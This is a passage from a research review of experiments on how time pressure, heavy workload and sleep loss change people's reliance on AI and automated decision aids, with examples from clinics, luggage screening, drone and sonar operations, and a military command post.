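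Every participant worked under three conditions. Normally, a correct answer earned 50 cents. Under time pressure, participants had to answer correctly within 30 seconds to earn the money. Under payment pressure, a wrong answer also cost them 80 cents. One group saw only the AI's verdict, another also saw highlighted words linked to each verdict, and a third read an explanation written by ChatGPT.

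Haduong and Smith measured how often people corrected a wrong first answer when the advice was right, and how often they kept a right first answer when the advice was wrong. Under the time limit, both rates fell for people who saw the highlighted words or the written explanations. The drops were significant for written explanations (p < 0.01 for each rate).

They conclude that the deadline made people rely more on the AI, and one participant admitted going along with its decision in the timed cases. But under the deadline, people accepted right advice less often and also resisted wrong advice less often. That looks more like a weaker ability to tell right advice from wrong, since greater deference alone should have made people accept more of both. The evidence isn't especially strong, because each person judged only eight reviews per condition, of which about two were relevant to each rate.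 Across all three groups, the statistical model reliably linked pressure only to weaker resistance to wrong advice.

The time limit was also generous. Participants took about 30 seconds per review in the other conditions and about 20 under the limit, so they rushed more than they needed to. The visible countdown and the risk of losing the bonus may have mattered more than a shortage of time. An officer who has four minutes to decide but believes there are only two could also rush unnecessarily.

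Payment pressure instead made people take 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer over the advice. Their accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because most people had no good way of telling a fake review from a real one. When the advice came with written explanations, they became slightly worse at using correct advice and at resisting wrong advice.

### When a deadline barely changed deference

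Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) reported that a 30-second timer reduced people's tendency to correct a faulty AI by 12 percentage points. The figure is accurate but easy to misread. The timer did not make 12% more people defer to the AI.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Participants could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions made it right on some questions and wrong on others. In the experiment on time pressure, 228 people had 30 seconds per question and 257 had no limit. Everyone also answered one question without the chatbot. Shaw and Nave scored a question as wrong if the participant ran out of time.

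| | No deadline | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot when it was available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct answers with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Correct answers without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |

The second and third rows cover only questions on which people consulted the chatbot. With the deadline, people followed its right answers less often and its wrong answers about as often as without it. They seemed to become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they did not accept more advice. In signal detection terms, d′ fell from 0.19 to −0.14, and the bias toward accepting shrank from −0.76 to −0.52. The drop in discrimination may be due to chance, because the deadline's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = 0.10).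 People also had little discrimination to lose, since even with unlimited time they could hardly tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

The 12 points come from a pooled analysis of three experiments, covering questions on which people consulted a chatbot that was wrong. They could follow it, reject it and answer correctly, or reject it and still answer wrongly. Under the deadline, the share who rejected it and answered correctly fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%. Most of that fall was matched by a rise of about 8 points, to 13.8%, in the share who rejected it and answered wrongly. The share who followed it rose by only about 4 points, from 76% to 80%.

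Shaw and Nave also report that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer uncritically, relative to successful correction (odds ratio 3.19, p = 0.044). The odds rose mostly because successful correction fell from about 18% to 6%, while surrender itself rose by only a few percentage points.

The pooled figure of 80% doesn't match the 72.3% in the table, although both should describe the same answers because only one experiment had a deadline. Timeouts may explain the difference. If a tenth of the questions timed out and were counted as not following the chatbot, 72.3% of all questions would be 80% of those answered. Among people who answered in time, the deadline would then have raised the rate of following wrong answers by about 5 points, which is still small next to the overall 13-point fall in accuracy. The chatbot can't be the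 main cause of that fall, because accuracy fell by 14 points on the question people answered without it.

In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave found that participants rejected wrong chatbot answers more often when they were offered small payments for correct answers and told after each question whether they had been right. Rejection of wrong answers rose from 20% to 42%, while acceptance of right answers rose slightly, from 88% to 92%. Payment pressure had no such benefit in Haduong and Smith's study, but they gave no feedback during the main task, and their participants had little to check the AI against, so higher stakes may not have made checking more worthwhile.

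In luggage screening, too, time pressure lowered accuracy without making people defer more. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images by moving a small viewing window with a mouse. The novices had either 5 or 10 seconds per image. In half the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time first marked the bag as safe or dangerous.

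Rieger and colleagues found no sign that hurried people depended more on the aid. Their accuracy did fall, from 90.4% with 10 seconds to 83.7% with 5, averaged over trials with and without the aid. Sensitivity, the ability to distinguish dangerous bags from safe ones, fell from 2.81 to 1.96. People also became more reluctant to call a bag dangerous, which may be partly because the researchers counted a timeout as a "safe" answer.

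Mouse tracking also measured how much of each image people searched. With the aid available, they stopped searching earlier on bags that contained no weapon, which suggests that they did use its advice to save effort. The deadline also reduced how much they searched, but it did not significantly change how much effort the aid saved them.

Rieger and colleagues suggest that it made sense for people not to depend on the aid, because they were right 88% of the time without it. That explanation fits people who had 10 seconds. But people who had 5 seconds were slightly less accurate than the aid and much worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones (1.96 against the aid's 2.59). They missed roughly one weapon in seven, while the aid missed one in 30. These figures suggest that the hurried participants relied on the aid too little.

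### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in whether getting advice took time. In the alien puzzles, the recommendation was already on the screen, so people could accept it immediately, while checking it took a lot of time. In the chatbot experiment, people had to open the chat, ask and read the reply before they had any advice to accept, so the deadline also made advice harder to get. Among military aids, a system that automatically marks vehicles on a drone feed resembles the alien puzzles, while a language model that an officer has to question resembles the chatbot.

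The experiments also differ in how much people could do without the aid. Rieger and colleagues point out that the earlier drone experiments used much stronger time pressure, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. Their participants had five seconds, which was enough to find most of the weapons. A mild deadline may therefore make people careless while they still work independently, and a harsher one may force them to rely on the aid. No experiment here tested enough deadlines to show where that change happens.

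The aid's quality relative to the person also matters. The hurried drone operators had good reason to depend on their highly reliable automation, but the luggage screeners had an aid no better than their own unhurried judgment. In Van Rossum's thesis on judging patterns, however, time pressure weakened people's aversion to the less accurate AI without increasing their reliance on the more accurate one. People need experience or feedback to learn how good an aid is, and a few dozen trials in a laboratory may not give them enough.

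Some experiments may underestimate the effect of time pressure because the same people worked both with and without it. Swaroop and colleagues first had 159 people alternate between timed and untimed five-minute blocks. When the advice came with the puzzle, over-reliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, not a significant difference (p = 0.13). But people kept working quickly after the timer disappeared, so Swaroop and colleagues ran the larger experiment, in which each person worked only with the timer or only without it. The pathology and hotel-review experiments also tested each person under both conditions, so hurried habits may have carried over into the untimed trials.

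Because of this carry-over, a unit that has just been through a rushed hour may keep accepting advice quickly in the calm hour that follows, even though it then has time to check. The experiment covered only 20 minutes of puzzles, so it can't show how long such a habit lasts.

### Advice before or after one's own judgment

Giving advice only after people have answered for themselves seems to reduce the harm from time pressure. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Some worked alone, and others had an aid of high or low reliability. When the aid's advice came before the inspection, the shorter time hurt performance with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter time hurt only the people working alone.

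One possible reason is that early advice affects the search itself. Someone who has already seen a "safe" mark may look less carefully and so have little independent evidence to check the aid against, whereas someone who gets the mark after searching can use it as a second opinion. Even with later advice, though, people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, because they still overruled it when it was right.

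Swaroop and colleagues also compared people who saw the AI's answer at once with people who answered first. Under the timer, the first group over-relied 59% of the time and the second 44%, but their accuracy was nearly the same, at 74% and 76%. If those who answered first avoided more of the AI's mistakes without becoming much more accurate, they probably made more errors of other kinds, for instance by rejecting some of its good answers.

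Under the timer, people also took longer when they had to answer before seeing the advice, spending 55 seconds per puzzle compared with 41 when they saw it immediately. At those speeds, they would earn about 50 points an hour by answering first and 65 by seeing the advice immediately, counting one point for each best answer and half a point for an inferior one. Requiring an officer with a queue of vehicles to identify to judge each one independently first would leave more of them unexamined. That requirement makes most sense when accepting a wrong identification is far worse than acting late, such as when deciding whether to strike.

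The effect of time pressure depends largely on which part of the decision it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving people less time for the first answer did not consistently raise their reliance on the AI, but giving them less time to reconsider usually lowered it, presumably because they stuck with the answer they already had. A system that asks for an officer's view first and then allows only a few seconds to respond to the AI could therefore lead the officer to rely too little on its advice.

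### Showing how the aid reached its answer

Designers often hope that people will use advice better if they can see the reasons for it. Tatasciore and Loft tested this under time pressure in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, using a task in which people manage uninhabited vehicles. They start from the premise that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate and that time pressure can make it less accurate. Transparency may not help under time pressure, because people need time to take in the extra information.

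Haduong and Smith's results give some reason for doubt. Without added pressure, explanations written by ChatGPT made people better at both accepting correct advice and resisting wrong advice. The time limit cancelled those gains, so an explanation that helps people when they have time may help little when they are in a hurry. Even without added pressure, people who saw the highlighted words used correct advice less often than people who saw no explanation, and the threat of losing money only offset that drop.

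The written explanations were also seriously flawed as a way to check the AI's verdicts. ChatGPT received a verdict and explained why it was correct, and it could do this for either verdict on the same review, so a hurried reader would find a fluent argument whether the AI was right or wrong. In the alien puzzles, the explanation named an intermediate symptom that people could look up in the rules. Over-reliance still rose under the timer, so giving people a reason they can check is not enough if they don't take the time to check it.

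The best candidate is probably a display that makes an error visible at a glance, as in the maze experiment, where the screen changed colour wherever the AI's route went through a wall. For target identification, this might mean showing the second sensor's image beside the AI's mark instead of behind a menu. Such a display makes checking faster, whereas a written explanation gives a hurried officer more to read. The maze experiment had no deadline, so the idea still needs to be tested under time pressure.

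### Some people over-rely more than others

Differences between people can be larger than the effect of a deadline. In the pathology experiment, the weight of advice was 0.06 lower for each step up a four-step scale of experience, which is about as much as the countdown raised it. The difference between the least and most experienced staff was therefore about 0.18. This is a correlation among 28 people, only two of whom had less than five years' experience, so it doesn't prove that experience makes people give advice less weight.

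Swaroop and colleagues divided their participants into those who over-relied on the AI more and those who over-relied less. Over-reliance in the first ten minutes predicted which group people would be in for the next ten, with or without the timer. On hard puzzles under time pressure, people prone to over-reliance scored 55% when they saw the AI's answer at once and 70% when they had to answer first. The others did about as well either way, but were faster with immediate advice. Swaroop and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, but it suggests that making everyone answer first would slow down people who don't need it.

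Questionnaires are an uncertain way to identify people who over-rely on AI. Personality scores did not significantly predict over-reliance in the alien puzzle experiment. In the chatbot experiment, people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow it, and the deadline did not noticeably change that relationship. But a trust score doesn't show whether someone can tell when the AI is wrong. Testing that requires watching how they handle advice that is sometimes wrong.

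Whether people over-rely on AI may also depend on whether they are in a hurry. In Swaroop and colleagues' smaller experiment, over-reliance during an initial timed block predicted who would over-rely later, but over-reliance during an initial untimed block did not. The untimed comparison included only 41 people, so it could easily have missed a real relationship. Still, an instructor can't assume that a trainee who uses an AI sensibly in a quiet classroom will also do so under time pressure.

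## Does a heavy workload lead to acceptance or to neglect?

A heavy workload can lead to either acceptance or neglect. It makes several tasks compete for attention, which a deadline on a single task does not. Busy people often stop checking an aid that works in the background, but they also dismiss many of the warnings that interrupt them. Which happens probably depends a good deal on what becomes of the advice if the person does nothing.

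### Automation that nobody is watching

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment, in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people with the changing one. When monitoring was their only task, people detected these malfunctions very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

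Workload alone can't explain this result, because both groups had the same manual tasks. The extra tasks likely gave people a reason to save attention, and the routine that never changed probably seemed safe to watch less closely.

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, similarly describe complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual ones. They note that this may be rational when the aid is very reliable, but that it can also happen when people don't trust the aid much, because other work is pressing. In eye-tracking studies that they review, operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the failures. Two research teams moved that display to the centre of the screen, but this didn't solve the problem. Putting the second sensor's image in front of the officer may therefore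 not be enough unless the error is also obvious at a glance.

Later work on command tasks also linked heavier workload to more reliance on automation (Biros, Daly and Gunsch, 2004). In *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025) had 30 people control simulated drones at three levels of workload, with an AI that issued alerts for one of the tasks. As workload rose, participants relied more on the AI, especially when the task it helped with had low priority. They also verified fewer of its alerts, although many were false. Alami and colleagues regard the greater reliance as a sensible way to shed work, but the drop in verification is harder to defend.

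Overload may also stop people from noticing that an aid has become less reliable. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy operators may stop tracking an aid's performance and rely on their earlier opinion of it. The paper's experiment involved only one task, so this remains a conjecture. If it is right, a heavy workload would preserve bad opinions of an aid as well as good ones, and an officer who had dismissed an early version of a system might keep ignoring a much better one.

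### A hard case is different from a pile of tasks

Researchers also use "workload" for the mental effort of a single difficult decision. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* by Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), 34 people identified objects in noisy pictures, first alone and then with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The experimenters estimated workload from electrical activity in the brain. When a picture caused little workload, people relied on the AI appropriately, and the two together did better than either alone. When a picture caused a lot, people relied on the AI too much and lost that advantage. Heatmaps explaining the AI's suggestions made no significant difference.

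This is good evidence about people judging unclear pictures, but we can learn little from it about busy people. Someone who can't make out a picture has almost nothing to check the AI against. Having to monitor a second radio channel doesn't make the picture any less clear, but it leaves less attention for looking at it.

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of earlier studies, found that automation bias can occur even when people are doing only one task. It typically appeared when people were making a diagnosis and the advice was complicated to verify. The review linked the bias to cognitive load, which suggests that more complex cases should make it worse.

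An experiment on prescribing did not support this. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine simulated patients. Each patient's list contained one dangerous drug. Students missed it 49% of the time without alerts and 8% of the time with correct alerts. When the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one, students missed the dangerous drug 78% of the time and left out the safe one 64% of the time. They had a drug reference throughout, and the experimenters had told them to check the alerts against it.

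Simple cases listed three drugs and complex ones eight. In a third version, the software interrupted a simple case with a dose calculation. Neither complexity nor interruption significantly changed how often students followed the faulty software:

| Cases with wrong alerts | Missed the dangerous drug | Left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple, with an interruption | 79.3% | 59.5% |
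| Complex | 75.0% | 64.2% |

One reason may be that the students could slow down. According to *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), which analysed the same experiment, the median complex case took 5 minutes 25 seconds and the median simple one 2 minutes 45 seconds. When students consulted the drug reference, they spent 19.5% of their time on it in complex cases and 33.6% in simple ones. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a minute of checking in either kind of case, or about 8 seconds per drug in complex cases and 18 in simple ones. Students were still just as likely in complex cases to open the reference that would have exposed the error. The people in the flight simulator had to keep steering, so they couldn't slow down to make time to monitor.

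Opening the reference didn't always help. Among students who looked up a drug after a false alert, 46% still left the drug out, although the reference contradicted the alert. An evaluator who recorded only which sources an officer opened would count cases like these as successful checks.

A further analysis, summarised in the same paper, found that students who missed dangerous drugs had experienced lower cognitive load than those who caught them. Checking takes effort, so the careful students probably felt busier because they were checking. A survey that only correlated how busy officers felt with how much they relied on AI could therefore give the impression that workload makes people more careful.

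### Warnings that busy people dismiss

Hospitals have the opposite problem, called alert fatigue, in which staff receive so many warnings that they stop responding to them. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians' software showed them reminders, such as those for vaccines or cancer screening, and alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

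Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, and the rate fell by 30% for each additional reminder. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With four reminders, the clinician would accept 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and so would be interrupted more often without following any more advice. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. These are comparisons between clinicians, and those who get more reminders may differ in other ways, such as having sicker patients.

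The number of patients or visits per year had no such relationship with acceptance. This is only weak evidence that being busy has no effect, because a yearly total doesn't show what else a clinician was doing when a warning appeared, and the records contained nothing about interruptions, multitasking or time pressure. The records do suggest that an aid can create the overload that leads people to ignore it.

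Alert fatigue might instead come from habituation, with people responding less to a warning the longer they have seen it. Ancker and colleagues tested this on six newly introduced reminders. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed an early peak in responses followed by a decline, and many patients had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation may therefore affect some warnings and not others.

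Low acceptance alone doesn't prove under-reliance, because a clinician may be right to dismiss a warning. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient, and in many cases the first decision may have been right. Ancker and colleagues could not check, because there were more than a million alerts to review.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse. In some hospitals, staff deliberately switched alarms off.

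False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a detector is good. Software that warns an officer when a target identification looks wrong might catch 95% of wrong identifications and mistakenly flag 5% of correct ones. If 10 identifications in 1,000 are wrong, it will produce about 9.5 real warnings and 49.5 false ones, so only 16% of its warnings will be real. An officer who learns this from experience will be tempted to close the warnings without reading them.

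### What happens if the person does nothing

The default action is what happens to the advice if the person does nothing more. In the flight simulator, the automation's output stood unless someone noticed a failure and stepped in. In the clinics, a reminder usually had no effect unless the clinician acted on it, often by ordering a test or a vaccine.

The theory that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit predicts that a heavy workload can lead to either acceptance or neglect. When other work makes checking too much effort, people end up accepting advice that takes effect by default and ignoring advice that lapses by default. Their attitude to the aid may be the same in both cases.

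Responses to the two kinds of drug alert described above differed widely. Students in the laboratory obeyed 64% of false alerts, while practising clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of all drug alerts, true or false. Obeying took the students less effort, because they could clear an alert by removing the drug but had to give a reason to keep it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the experimenters had also told them the alerts were highly accurate, and each student saw only a few. The clinicians typically received about a thousand drug alerts a year, nearly a third of them repeats, and had far more experience with which to judge the software's advice.

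Alami and colleagues' drone operators also behaved unexpectedly. They had many false alerts and a heavy workload, which should have led them to ignore the AI, yet they relied on it more and verified it less. Perhaps acting on an alert was easier than investigating it, or perhaps one laboratory session was too short for them to lose patience with false alerts.

An experiment with a language-model chatbot counts against the idea that overloaded people simply prefer to leave things as they are. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, gave 1,648 people either a few easy questions or a taxing series of comparisons to work out and remember. The chatbot then offered a choice, sometimes describing one option as the existing arrangement. The taxing conversation clearly raised mental demand but did not strengthen the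 preference for the existing arrangement. In a budget decision, the size of that preference was 0.78 after the easy conversation and 0.79 after the hard one.

The chatbot gave no recommendations, so the experiment didn't measure reliance on AI advice. Participants also had to type an answer whichever option they chose, so keeping the existing arrangement saved them no effort. The result weakens the case that people generally favor defaults under load, but it doesn't settle whether they let advice stand because challenging it takes work. A direct test would give equally busy people the same aid and vary only whether unanswered advice takes effect or lapses.

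Load made people more sensitive to wording in two of the three problems that tested this. In a choice between a safe and a risky plan, the effect of describing the same outcomes differently rose from 0.21 to 0.73 under load. A busy officer might likewise react differently to "80% likely to be a launcher" and "20% likely to be something else".

### A long summary and a pop-up warning

Suppose an AI has condensed 40 patrol reports into five pages for the officer in the command post. If the officer does nothing more, the summary goes to the commander. Checking it against every report at four minutes each would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. The officer can't catch some errors by reading the summary alone, because a summary that omits a report about refugees on a road reads as smoothly as a complete one. A heavy workload will probably push the officer toward accepting the summary, even if they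 know that language models make mistakes.

The same officer's screen also shows pop-up warnings about doubtful identifications. Each one covers part of the map. Following it means opening another sensor, while dismissing it takes one click, so a heavy workload makes neglect more likely. Within the same hour, the officer could rely too much on the summary and too little on the warnings, and the average acceptance rate across both would look normal.

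The remedies therefore differ. For the summary, the staff could require the officer to open the source behind the few claims on which the commander's decision depends. That is quicker than checking everything, but it won't reveal a missing report, and the prescribing students showed that people can open a source and still miss what it says. For the warnings, the obvious step is to send fewer, starting with repeats. This helps but may not help much. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. The staff could also change when warnings appear. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. An officer is more likely to heed a warning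 about a vehicle if it appears while they are deciding about that vehicle.

Designers can also reverse the default, for example by blocking a strike until the officer has answered the warning and given a reason for going ahead. Busy officers would then probably obey more warnings, including false ones, as the students did when they left out safe drugs. That may be worthwhile if it prevents a strike on a fuel truck with civilians beside it, but not if the officer has to stop an incoming missile.

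## Does sleep loss make people defer to machines?

The main experiments with decision aids don't show that sleep loss makes people defer to machines more, even though tired people look for ways to save effort. In the most direct experiment, people who had been awake for more than 20 hours checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than they did by day, and fewer of them made an error by following it. Navy sonar operators showed no clear change over a day and a night awake. But an experiment with human advisers suggests that sleep loss does make people defer more. Tired people are also bad at learning from unexpected results, which could matter a great deal if an aid became less reliable during an operation.

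### More checking before dawn

Researchers in Berlin had 32 engineering students run a simulated life-support system. It ran by itself until a fault, such as a leaking valve, set off an alarm. The student then had to identify the fault and order the right repair. An automated aid supplied a diagnosis with each alarm, and for half the students it also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. To check the diagnosis, students had to click on tank levels, flow meters and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Meanwhile, they had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

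The students had practised diagnosing faults by hand for four hours and had all passed a 45-minute test. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check it. Each student then worked two sessions a week apart, one starting at 10 a.m. and the other at 4 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave 36 correct diagnoses before making its only mistake, late in the second session. Half of the students had their second session by day and half at night.

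| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant readings opened before ordering a repair | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Tired people may simply be slower, which would explain the longer times but not why they opened more readings. A rise from 92% to 97% looks too small to cut seven errors to one, but the averages hide big differences between students. Over the daytime session, the seven who followed the wrong diagnosis opened about 76% of the relevant readings, and fewer as time went on, while the nine who caught it opened 95%. On the faulty diagnosis itself, the seven opened 62% and the nine opened all of them. So some students became complacent during the day, but hardly any did at night.

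The researchers had thought tired students might well check less to save effort, because earlier work on similar control tasks had found that sleepy operators sampled less information. They suggest instead that the students knew they were prone to error and compensated, much as Hockey's theory allows, and that checking may also have helped them stay awake. The difference matters on a busy night, when people who check to guard against their own mistakes should still try to do so, but people who check to fight off boredom no longer need to.

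Another suggestion was that lost sleep makes people less willing to take risks, but the evidence is divided. In *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, a review from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Kayser, Puig and Estepp (2022) write that sleep-deprived people are more likely to take risks.

### What the extra care cost

The students' care slowed their responses to the icon as the night session went on, even while the aid was working. By day, the aid freed some of their attention, and they responded in 1.9 seconds with the aid and 2.0 seconds without it. They rated the night session as more effortful, but they kept up the carbon dioxide readings as well as they did by day.

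The aid that carried out repairs did most to protect tired students' performance. With it they identified faults as fast at night as by day, while students who received only a diagnosis were slower at first. But when the experimenters removed the aids for the last 40 minutes, the students who had relied on the repair aid had much more trouble working by hand at night than by day, and the other group did not. A more automated aid may therefore help more on a night shift while it works, but leave tired operators less able to take over if it fails.

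The result on errors is striking but fragile, because it rests on one wrong diagnosis and two groups of 16 students. An exact test on the counts gives p = 0.04, but p would be 0.11 if one more student had followed the aid at night. With groups this small, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 30% at night and as low as 20% by day. The finding that people checked more is somewhat more reliable, because every student worked in both conditions and faced many faults.

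The conditions also favoured careful work. Faults came about once every seven minutes, so there was time to check each one. The students had just heard a warning about the aid, knew which readings to open, and had to work through only one night of sleep loss. The experiment shows that sleep loss doesn't always make people complacent, but not that it makes soldiers careful.

### The same task at five in the morning

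The Berlin students were short of sleep and also working at the hour when the body is least alert. Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in their NASA-funded study, *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*. They used the same life-support simulation with 49 people, who came in at either 5 in the morning or 5 in the afternoon and did not have to stay up overnight.

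The early group checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the afternoon group, especially in the period before the aid's first wrong diagnosis. Clegg and colleagues take this as a sign that people at a low point in their daily rhythm keep themselves engaged instead of passively watching the automation. When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, the early group took more steps to confirm it than they had for the previous correct one, while the afternoon group took the same number for both. The difference between the two groups' patterns fell just short of significance (p = 0.08), so the evidence for this contrast is tentative.

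The extra checking didn't lead to better repairs. When the aid was wrong, 17% of repair orders were correct, compared with 89% when it was right, and the time of day made no difference. These participants had received 30 to 40 minutes of instruction and a single practice fault, so some of them probably opened the right readings without seeing what was wrong. But lack of skill can't fully explain the errors, because 66% of their repair orders were correct when the aid was later unavailable. The wrong diagnosis must have misled many of them. Like the students who looked up a drug and still obeyed a false alert, these participants show that people can check more without making fewer errors.

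### Sonar operators over a day and a night

The best military evidence comes from Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. They studied 36 active-duty personnel formally trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. The operators went just over 24 hours without sleep or caffeine and did a realistic version of the task four times, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. In three of the four sessions, software circled possible targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates that are secret. By the last session, the operators' average sleepiness had risen from 4 to 8 on a nine-point scale, where 8 means staying alert takes some effort.

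The operators accepted 26.8% of the wrong cues when rested, 21.2% after midnight and 23.1% the next morning. Smith and colleagues report that misuse of the aid did not change with fatigue, but their statistics are less definite. They used Bayes factors, which show how much better the results fit one hypothesis than another. For wrong cues the factor was 1.01, so the results fitted "something changed" and "nothing changed" about equally well. The study therefore can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction, though it shows no sign of a sharp rise in over-reliance. The evidence is stronger for correct cues, where operators rejected about a fifth throughout and the results fitted "nothing changed" almost ten times better than "something changed".

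The operators did finish faster, taking 103 minutes when rested and 73 by the last session, without finding fewer targets. Their trust in the aid fell from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, but they didn't reject more of its cues, so their reliance didn't follow their trust.

Tired operators' confidence also became a poorer guide to their accuracy. Smith and colleagues scored this on a scale where 0.5 means confidence is unrelated to being right and 1 means operators are always more confident in their correct detections than in their false ones. The score fell from 0.75 to 0.70 because tired operators became more confident in their false detections. In real operations, commanders use these ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object. Fatigue could therefore do harm by making false detections look more certain to commanders, even if operators accept no more wrong cues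 than before.

It is hard to attribute any of this to fatigue, however, because the operators gained practice as they grew tired. Smith and colleagues combined the morning and evening sessions into one rested baseline. About half of the operators had used the aid in the morning. The rest had used it in the evening, after doing the task once without it. The results differ when the two sessions are analysed separately.

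| Sessions with the aid | 7 a.m. | 6 p.m. | 12.30 a.m. | 7 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cues accepted | 30.9% | 22.7% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct cues rejected | 20.8% | 22.2% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Minutes taken | 112 | 94 | 84 | 73 |
| How well confidence matched accuracy | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Most of the drop in accepted wrong cues, and most of the decline in the confidence score, had appeared by 6 p.m., before anyone had missed any sleep. Sleepiness then doubled, but neither figure changed much. The first two columns describe different people, in groups of fewer than 20, so the differences between them could be chance. Still, practice explains them at least as well as fatigue does. Smith and colleagues argue against practice because operators didn't rate themselves as more familiar with the aid over time, but people can get better at a task without feeling that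 they know the software any better. A rested group doing the same four sessions would have shown whether practice or fatigue was responsible.

The study also had no night session without the aid, so it can't show whether the cues helped tired operators keep up their performance. Smith and colleagues doubt that the cues helped, because operators in their earlier research kept up their performance without them.

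A small US Army experiment suggests that fatigue might sharpen people's judgment of an aid. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, put 22 drone operators in a simulator after a duty day of more than 12 hours. Their target-finding aid was accurate either 90% or 70% of the time. The operators who felt most tired trusted the 90% aid more, and the 70% aid less, than the others did. But with two aids and three levels of fatigue, each group averaged fewer than four people, and scores on the standard trust questionnaires did not differ between the two aids.

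Wilson and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wohleber and colleagues in which people supervising several drones depended less on unreliable automation as they tired. To explain such results, Wilson and colleagues suggest that monitoring an aid takes effort, so tired people may stop using the aid and decide for themselves. This would look like healthy scepticism, but it would also lead them to ignore the aid when it was right.

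### When there is nothing to check

The clearest evidence that tired people defer more comes from *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016). The researchers asked 96 students, 46 of whom had been awake for 24 hours, to estimate the flight distances between European cities. The students then saw an estimate from one of two advisers, whose ranks they knew, and could revise their own. One adviser had come 7th out of 100 in an earlier test and was off by 16% on average, while the other had come 52nd and was off by 55%.

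Students who had stayed up moved 43% of the way toward the advice, compared with 34% for rested students. The difference was clear for the weaker adviser (34% against 22%) but uncertain for the better one (53% against 47%, p = 0.12). As in the pathology experiment, the measure ignores the direction of revisions, so more erratic revisions could explain part of the difference, though probably not all of it.

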